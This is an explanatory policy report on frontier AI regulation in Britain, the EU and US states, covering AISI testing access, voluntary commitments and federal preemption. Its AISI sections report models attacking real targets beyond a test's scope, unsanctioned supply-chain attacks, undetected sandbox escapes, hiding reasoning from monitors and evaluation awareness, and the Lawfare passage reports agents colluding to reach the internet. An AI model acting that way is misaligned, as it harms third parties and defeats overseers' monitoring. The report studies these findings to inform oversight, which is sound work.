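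Most of the leading developers, then, kept the promise that was easiest to check. The evidence on the harder promises is less encouraging. PauseAI has accused Google of breaking its pledges. Anthropic and Meta had both promised to stop development if they could not make a model safe enough, but they have since rewritten their policies.

Neither rewrite is clearly a breach, because each company sets its own thresholds and the commitments name nobody to settle disputes. The company in the earlier example, which raised its biological threshold just before releasing its model, could explain the change on its website and claim, with some justification, to have kept its Seoul pledge.

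In a separate commitment at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, four major developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report that three of them had not given AISI that access by late April 2024. When asked whether voluntary commitments were enough, the British technology ministry replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

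### What AISI does with the access it gets

Access improved a great deal after that. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of research into the abilities of more than 30 frontier systems in areas including cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. In late 2024 AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 and published the results. According to *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, by the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), the institute has more than a hundred technical experts. The AI Office's safety unit has less than half as many staff.

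Developers often give AISI a version of the model with some safeguards switched off. Testers can then learn what the model would do if a user got past those safeguards, which someone using the public product may never see.

A cybersecurity test in July 2026 showed that such access can be both useful and risky. AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a "capture the flag" exercise, in which a model must retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left the internet connected, their standard practice at the time, and had disabled the model's cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, about 21%, the model took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations.

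AISI published a report on the incident on 4 August and no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests. It then recreated the exercise in simulation to find out why the model had behaved that way. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. The model also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models showed similar problems.

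A regulator that read only company filings would have struggled to learn this. The investigation depended on rerunning the test many times with small changes and on comparing models from competitors that would be unlikely to share them with each other. It also began with a mistake by the government's own testers, so it does little to support unlimited access without controls.

AISI changed its method for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by having another AI model simulate the whole environment, so that nothing Astra did could reach a real target. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. AISI ran these tests before Astra's release on 3 September but did not publish them until 28 September, so OpenAI's customers could use the model for more than three weeks before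 they could read the findings. No rule obliges AISI to publish by the release date, or the developer to delay release until AISI publishes.

### The December report on monitoring

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, summarises results from the institute's tests of unreleased models. Developers increasingly use one AI model to monitor another's actions, written reasoning, or both, and to try to stop it before it does harm. The accompanying technical paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties this monitoring depends on are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

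*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, summarises the main experiments. In one, models had to solve mathematics problems without writing out any working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, while the best earlier model had managed problems that would take about six. Monitoring a model by reading its reasoning reveals less when the model can work out more without writing it down.

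A second experiment tested whether models could leave specified content out of their written reasoning when told to. Newer models did this better than older ones but still had difficulty doing it over tens of thousands of words.

In the third, models tried to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of its runs overall. In the least protected sandbox, 45% of the attempts it did make succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. If it refused about as often there as elsewhere, it escaped unnoticed in roughly one run in six. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

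These results come from a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and they do not show how often models evade monitoring in ordinary use. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be under evaluation, so its behaviour there may not be a reliable guide to its behaviour elsewhere. Even so, AISI saw no sign that the trends would reverse by themselves.

AISI could thus use its own measurements of several companies' models to answer some of the questions the European Commission had to ask OpenAI and Anthropic in November. The figures also include a model code-named DERWENT, whose developer AISI did not identify. That anonymity may well be a condition of early access, and it means the public can't tell whose model it should worry about.

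### Seventeen days without access

The weakness of a voluntary arrangement became clear in September 2026. According to Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 early that month without submitting it to AISI, the first time the company had bypassed the institute. Anthropic had made the model available only to some American organisations and said it was working with the US government to widen access.

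On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until American agencies had tested them. A US official called this the policy for "every new frontier model". AISI had nevertheless tested GPT-6 Astra before its release three weeks earlier, perhaps because the American review was already complete.

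The Trump administration then reversed its decision, as the Straits Times reported on 12 October in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The interruption lasted 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri's *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026). By then the public had been using the September models for almost three weeks, so AISI had lost its chance to test them before release. It did get a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic launched in November.

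Neither company necessarily broke its Seoul commitments, since these let a company's home government decide which other bodies should test its models. The episode shows that AISI's access depends on decisions by both the developer and the American government, so a good relationship with the developer does not guarantee it.

### Where legislation stands

In its 2024 election manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models. In the King's Speech that July, which sets out the government's plans for the parliamentary session, the government promised to look for appropriate legislation but named no bill. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the government would make the companies' voluntary agreements legally binding in 2025, but it did not do so.

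A new parliamentary session began in 2026, but the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) confirmed that the UK still had no legislative framework for frontier AI by November. The cross-party committee of MPs found ten gaps, including the lack of any power to obtain access to models, require incident reports or halt a deployment, and the lack of independent checks on companies' safety claims. It made recommendations on each gap and also proposed a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm.

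Some of these gaps would be easy to fill from existing texts. All three binding regimes require incident reports, and California and the EU protect at least some whistleblowers. Only the EU's rules offer a precedent for the power to halt a deployment. Safeguards against the committee's concern, "irreversible release", in which a developer publishes a model's weights and can never recall them, would need new drafting because neither state law has special safeguards for it.

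In his speech on 12 October, Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" but added that the government would not rely on law alone. He compared AISI to the factory inspectorate that Parliament created in 1833, after earlier laws to protect children in mills had failed because nobody could enforce them. The comparison is a good argument for expertise, but it also counts against the present arrangement. Parliament gave the first four inspectors the right to enter a mill without the owner's consent, while AISI, with more than a hundred experts, has no such right.

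A backbench proposal goes much further. The Labour MP Alex Sobel was due to present the UK Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September. The bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, would ban anyone from building superintelligent AI in Britain and require ministers to watch for and limit work that might lead to it, Jones reports. Bills of this kind rarely become law without government support.

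The prime minister, Andy Burnham, has put more emphasis on an international agreement. At the end of November, AISI's directors warned him that current safety techniques had significant limitations, with "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems" (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). Burnham quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee on 30 November, according to The Straits Times (*Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). He wants the G20 countries to agree on principles that include human control, transparency and independent verification.

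Barker (2026) notes in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* that Britain will host the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027. Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait that long, but he did not announce a domestic bill to cover the interim.

### Should Parliament give AISI a right of access?

Under the voluntary system, AISI often has the model itself before release, which the binding regimes don't guarantee their regulators. The AI Office may not see even a Model Report until release or later. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI's pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. A company can fix these quietly before launch, and it has more reason to be frank with researchers who can't fine it.

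Voluntary testing also adapts quickly. AISI redesigned its cyber tests within weeks of the July incident. Legislators would have needed far longer to agree on a test, and might well have written the old version into law.

The case against voluntary access is that developers can withhold it when it matters most. A developer has the strongest motive to refuse when it expects a bad result or is racing a competitor. Some testers already say they get far less time with a model before release than they used to, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). AISI also has no power to act if it disagrees with the developer about what the results mean. The committee makes the same point about differences between public and company safety assessments.

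A reserve power seems the best answer to most of this. AISI would still work by agreement, but a minister or separate regulator could require access if a developer refused. Keeping the power outside the institute would preserve some of the trust its researchers rely on. Developers would also have less reason to refuse, because refusing would no longer prevent the test.

Even so, such a power would not have helped much in September. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that companies in America and China, outside British jurisdiction, develop most advanced models. Parliament could make access a condition of selling a model in Britain, but Anthropic was not offering Mythos 5.1 there. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI should also build influence that does not depend on early access. Several other national institutes already use Inspect, AISI's free testing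 software, and the institute could help set standards for private testing firms.

### What the British approach adds to a developer's work

For now the UK passes the consistency test, because nothing in the Seoul commitments forbids what the EU, California or New York requires. That could change if the UK created a right of access to models and the White House turned its September request into a binding order. The UK would then require a developer to hand over a model while the US forbade it, a more direct conflict than any between the EU and the two states.

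The framework a company publishes for California covers most of what it promised in Seoul, provided the framework also commits the company not to proceed when risks stay above its threshold. OpenAI's combined framework includes this commitment, but a framework that met only California's minimum might not.

An AISI test can also count towards a company's duties elsewhere. Suppose the company in the earlier example lets AISI test its model from 22 February to 19 March 2027. It can mention the test in its state transparency reports. It can also offer the test to the AI Office as an independent evaluation of the risks AISI examined, if the testers were qualified and had adequate access and time. The company should still arrange another evaluator, since AISI is not obliged to test the model and the US government might again ask the company to wait.

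The UK fails the recognition test because it has no statute under which it could accept documents prepared for another regime, and neither the EU nor the states give legal weight to commitments made in Seoul. A developer that has kept all its Seoul commitments must still prove separately that it complies with EU, California and New York law.

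## Recognition between regimes and US federal preemption

SB 53 and the RAISE Act each let a state office accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of the state's own. No other clause in the binding regimes lets a developer comply by following another government's law, and there is not yet a federal rule for the states to accept. Federal officials and legislators have spent a year pursuing preemption, under which federal law would displace state rules whether or not the states agreed.

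### How a federal rule could stand in for a state report

California's clause comes at the end of its reporting section, which CounselStack reproduces. It works in six steps:

1. OES adopts a regulation designating a federal law, regulation or guidance document. The clause uses the word "may", so a developer can't force OES to act.
2. The document has to meet two conditions. Its standards for reporting critical safety incidents must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and it must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. It need not require any report to California.
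3. A developer that wants to follow the federal rule declares this to OES.
4. California then treats the developer as complying with the reporting section, to the extent that it follows the federal rule.
5. If the developer breaks the federal rule, it has violated SB 53.
6. The arrangement lasts until the developer withdraws its declaration or OES revokes the regulation. OES must revoke it if the federal document stops meeting the conditions.

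The fifth step can make a developer's duties stricter than California's own requirements. Suppose a federal agency issued guidance asking developers to report any theft of model weights within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt. A developer that had declared its intent to follow the guidance and then did not report a harmless theft would have violated California law, although SB 53 alone would not have required the report. The declaration would let California enforce federal guidance that is normally not binding.

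A developer can avoid this by not making the declaration, or by withdrawing it. It would have to weigh the convenience of a single report against the extra duties.

The substitution also covers only the reporting section. A different section requires the safety framework, the transparency report and the summaries to OES of risks from internal use, so a developer following a federal rule would still have to produce all three under California law.

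New York sets the same two conditions, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, and DIGIT must likewise revoke a designation that no longer meets them. The developer must notify the state that it is using the federal route and, as Cooley explains, send the state a copy of each federal report at the same time as it reports to the federal authorities. New York's own form and deadline therefore do not apply to these reports.

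Because California and New York have different deadlines, one state could accept a federal rule that the other had to reject. For example, a federal ten-day deadline would be stricter than California's 15 days but much looser than New York's 72 hours. A developer could then use the federal report in California but would still have to file separately in New York.

Neither California nor New York is known to have designated a federal rule. After New York's final text became law in March 2026, Davis Polk observed that there was no federal incident-reporting standard for the state to accept.

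### OpenAI asks California to recognise the Code

In August 2025, while SB 53 was still before the legislature, OpenAI made a much broader proposal in a letter to Governor Newsom. The company asked California to treat a developer as complying with state requirements if the developer had signed the EU's Code or made a safety agreement with a federal agency.

Newsom signed SB 53 the following month without either provision. The statute does not accept the Code for any purpose. Its clause on incident reports is limited to laws, regulations and guidance documents, so an agreement between one company and a federal agency would not fit it. New York's clause has the same limit.

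OpenAI's argument about compliance costs was reasonable, because the Code is stricter than SB 53 on most subjects and a developer that follows it has already done most of the work SB 53 requires. But Californians would have lost access to the framework itself, which the Code does not require developers to publish, and reports about a Californian company's models would have gone to the EU instead of California.

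The request also referred to signing the Code, which is different from following it, and California would have needed some way to learn that a signatory had broken it. SB 53 solves this problem for federal rules by making a breach of them a breach of state law. With the Code, the Attorney General would have had to enforce promises whose details the company had sent only to the AI Office.

OpenAI has since gained part of the benefit on its own through its combined framework, but each regulator still judges the framework under its own law.

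### What the AI Act could accept from America

The AI Act has no clause recognising SB 53 or the RAISE Act. A provider of a model with systemic risk can show that it complies by relying on the Code, by meeting a harmonised standard once the EU has published one, or by "alternative adequate means". The third route comes closest to letting a provider use documents it prepared under the American laws.

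If a developer outside the Code, such as Meta, offered the Commission the framework and transparency report it had published in California, the Commission could accept them as evidence for the parts of Article 55 that they covered. It would probably also ask how the company had assessed manipulation, which SB 53 leaves out, and how it knew that its safeguards were adequate. The company would need further documents to answer. Even if these satisfied the Commission, its decision would rest on the whole file, and compliance with SB 53 would still not count as compliance with Article 55 in the next case.

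Harmonised standards may eventually do more to reduce duplicate work. If European standards bodies based one on an international standard, a developer could follow a single set of procedures and receive a legal presumption of conformity in the EU. It could also cite the same standard in its California and New York frameworks, although the standard would have no special legal weight there.

### Sharing reports without recognising them

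Regulators can cooperate without accepting each other's rules. The easiest way is for the developer to send every regulator the same information. This requires no new law, but it doesn't help when the developer wants to withhold information from some of them.

The states can also pass on the reports they receive. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), New York's regulator may send them to "other governmental entities". That phrase is broad enough to include California and perhaps the AI Office. California's list of recipients doesn't mention foreign regulators, and the "appropriate state agencies" on it may be only California's own.

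In September 2026, Keshav Narayan proposed in the legal publication Lawfare that New York share confidential reports with other states through an existing secure platform for financial regulators. New York is well placed to try this because DIGIT is part of its Department of Financial Services. According to the article, no legislature would have to act first.

Narayan begins with the concern that some of the worst risks may arise before a model is released, because developers often run more advanced models internally, sometimes with fewer safeguards. The main example is the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that would normally block risky hacking. The AI agents being tested were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they found an unintended way to communicate and worked together to reach the internet.

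That example also shows a limit of the proposal, since a state can use a secure channel to share only the reports it has received. New York would probably not require a report of a similar attack in 2027 if nobody were injured, so DIGIT might have only a later summary of risks from internal use to share.

Confidentiality is another difficulty. California's public-records exemption covers incident reports submitted to OES under SB 53. A copy from New York might not qualify, so OES would need to find another exemption before promising to keep it confidential. A state without a frontier AI law might have no suitable exemption. New York would do well to settle this in written agreements before sending any reports, particularly since a report could describe a weakness the developer had not yet fixed.

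Sharing reports would give smaller states a warning they could not get otherwise. The developer would still have to file its own report with OES, even if DIGIT had already forwarded one.

### What it takes to preempt a state law

Preemption is the power of federal law to displace state law, which comes from the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution. Congress can preempt state laws expressly, by stating in a statute that states may not regulate a subject. Courts can also infer preemption when federal rules cover a field so fully that they leave no room for state rules, or when a state law conflicts with a federal one.

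Every form of preemption requires a valid federal law. Congress has passed no statute on the safety of frontier models, so a court would struggle to find a federal statute that California's SB 53 conflicts with.

President Trump tried to curb state AI laws through Executive Order 14365, which he signed on 11 December 2025, eight days before Governor Hochul signed the first version of the RAISE Act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), the order told the attorney general to form an AI Litigation Task Force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some of the money in a federal broadband programme. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department was to identify such laws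 by 11 March and refer those that conflicted with federal policy to the task force.

An executive order directs federal officials and can lead to lawsuits or put pressure on a state's budget, but it cannot repeal a state law or excuse a developer from obeying one. To block a state law, the task force must persuade a judge that the law violates the Constitution or an existing federal statute. A state that lost broadband money could also sue, arguing that Congress sets the conditions on funds it has appropriated.

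Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, wrote four days after the order that the president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws". He is right on that narrow legal point, but the order could still do harm because a state may prefer to weaken a law rather than defend it.

### The Colorado lawsuit

Colorado shows how that can happen, though the evidence is mixed. Its 2024 AI Act, which dealt mainly with discrimination by AI systems, was the only state law the executive order singled out. xAI sued to block the Act on 9 April 2026, arguing that it violated the Constitution, and the Justice Department joined the case later that month. The law firm Proskauer thought this was the federal government's first attempt since the order to invalidate a state AI law.

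On 14 May, five weeks after xAI sued, Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement for the act, based on notices. EPIC complained that the new law removed many of the safety and testing requirements. No court had ruled, so the suits left no precedent on how far a state can regulate AI. Proskauer mentions earlier efforts to amend the act and delay its effective date, so the suits may have hastened the change but didn't start it.

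No similar suit against SB 53 or the RAISE Act is known. Either law would be harder to challenge than Colorado's was, because both mostly require companies to describe their own safety practices and follow them. Companies like Anthropic also publicly supported SB 53. A challenger might argue that the compulsory reports violate free speech or that one state is regulating the whole country's AI industry. Those arguments would rest on the Constitution and would not require a federal AI statute.

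On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, voted to seek comments on a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's would be "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. Even if courts accepted the FTC's theory, it would apply poorly to SB 53, because the proposed statement is about the accuracy of AI output and SB 53 sets no rules on what a developer's model should answer.

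The order has not stopped states from legislating. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging* (2026) reported that, six months after the order, states were increasingly doing what the president had warned them against. During those six months, New York finished its amendment and Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315.

### The bills in Congress

Congress could preempt state AI laws, which the order cannot do. On 20 March 2026 the White House asked it, in a legislative framework, for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The frontier-model bill that has advanced furthest came instead from a partnership between Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat.

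The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act was released as a discussion draft in June. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the draft's main concession to the industry, a three-year block on state laws about AI development.

Sources disagree about whether the draft would override the existing frontier laws. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that it would not. But a question-and-answer document from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as laws the draft would "federalize". This document is the better evidence because it comes from the sponsor, and "federalize" suggests that federal duties would have replaced the state ones.

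The sponsors narrowed the preemption before introducing the bill in July as the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and records the bill's last action as its referral to two House committees on 23 July. The bill would require safety frameworks and independent assessments and let federal officials enforce these requirements, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*.

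Broadband Breakfast reports that Section 9(b) of the bill would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in the areas of transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reporting. These areas cover most of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, as well as the Illinois audit requirement. States could still apply their general laws, regulate businesses that use AI, protect minors and set terms for their own purchases.

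SB 53's fate could depend on the meaning of "new". If the word refers to obligations that states create after the federal act, SB 53 would survive, but California could not tighten it, so the injury condition that kept the summer's break-ins out of its reporting rules would remain. If "new" means anything beyond what federal law requires, SB 53's duties in the three areas would be preempted too. The first reading fits the ordinary meaning of the word better, although the sponsors' aim of preventing a patchwork favours the second.

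California's whistleblower protections fall outside the three areas, so they would probably survive on either reading. That would be useful because the FRONTIER Act doesn't create its own channel for employees to report violations, an omission that Americans for Responsible Innovation criticizes.

In November Trahan proposed a different rule, "floor preemption", under which the federal act would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. Broadband Breakfast asks who would decide which laws are more protective. The frontier laws would be hard to compare in this way. If a federal rule required developers to report stolen weights within five days, whether or not anyone was hurt, New York's 72-hour rule would be faster but narrower, because it covers theft only after an injury. A court could reach different answers depending on whether it compared the deadlines, the definitions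 or the two laws as a whole.

A federal floor would also fit poorly with the states' equivalence clauses, which let a state designate a federal rule only if that rule is substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. If a state law survived preemption because it was clearly more protective, the federal rule would usually fail that condition, and the developer would have to follow both.

The Senate has a more ambitious draft. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. Developers would be free of the states' paperwork, but the federal government could stop their releases, a power no state has. Preemption would not make the rules lighter overall then, and the biggest developers might well prefer the state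 laws.

| Federal measure | Effect on state frontier laws | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order | None directly; lawsuits and loss of some broadband money | In force; no known suit against SB 53 or the RAISE Act |
| FTC policy statement | Would assert implied preemption of conflicting laws | Proposed in July |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Would bar "new" obligations in three areas | In House committees |
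| Trahan's revision | Would keep more protective state laws | Proposed in November |
| Senate draft | Would override state AI laws | Reported in September |

Any bill not passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to start again. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, note that Democrats will control both chambers in January. They think the midterm elections could bring a federal standard but will not end the patchwork of state laws.

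Democratic control of the House makes its next bill more likely to set minimum requirements that states can exceed than to limit what states can require. But President Trump can veto any bill, and a law that preserved the strictest states' rules would be far from the minimal standard his White House asked for. A compromise would require both sides to accept something they have spent a year opposing, so the RAISE Act will probably take effect on 1 January without a federal law preempting it.

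### One federal rule or several state laws

In January, the attorney general's memo *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (Department of Justice, 2026) repeated the president's complaint that "50 different regulatory regimes" burden start-ups. This is a weak argument against the frontier laws, because only three states have them, their texts are nearly the same, and the main duties don't apply to small companies.

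Obernolte and Trahan make a better argument in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. They call many of the states' efforts serious work but point out that the risks "don't stop at state lines". A biological attack enabled by a Californian company's model could happen anywhere. They also want a framework that can outlast a change of administration, which an executive order or a voluntary testing agreement might not.

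The national government can also build expertise that the states lack. The June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, up from about $15 million now. It would also have let CAISI pay technical experts more than normal government salaries. A well-funded CAISI would be much better able than OES or DIGIT to tell that a model's biological test was faulty.

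Defenders of the state laws worry that a federal law would take power away from states. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, told the Washington Examiner that the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". A ceiling would prevent states from responding when a rule proved inadequate. The summer's break-ins are already one reason for them to respond, and other states will be able to see whether the Illinois audit works.

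Public Knowledge, a consumer group, objected to the June draft. According to a statement from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, it came to support the FRONTIER Act after the sponsors narrowed the preemption to the catastrophic-risk issues that the bill itself addresses. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, called the June draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework but said Congress should not pass it as written. It wanted narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

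Both groups treat preemption as a trade, which seems right. A federal law that provided for model testing, required prompt reports of escapes and thefts, and supplied the staff to enforce both could reasonably replace most of SB 53. A law that only copied SB 53 and barred California from improving it would save developers a few filings but freeze a definition that failed its first test. Congress can reduce that risk by setting a minimum standard that states can exceed, or by having preemption expire unless Congress renews it. The three-year limit in the June draft was at least sensible in that respect.

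### A route through an international agreement

A federal law would settle the relationship between the US federal government and the states, but not between the US and Europe. The EU has renewed its push for an international agreement on AI, and Britain's prime minister wants the G20 to adopt common principles. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith expect that the new Congress could bring closer ties with Europe.

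A shared standard for incident reports would be more useful than principles such as "human control", which would be too general to let one regime accept another's paperwork. Some of the necessary legal provisions already exist. If the US government adopted such a standard as federal guidance, and it was strict enough, OES and DIGIT could designate it under their existing clauses. The Commission could accept the same reports as part of a developer's alternative adequate means, or revise its own template to match. A developer would then write one report for all three regulators, although it would still have to send a copy to New York.
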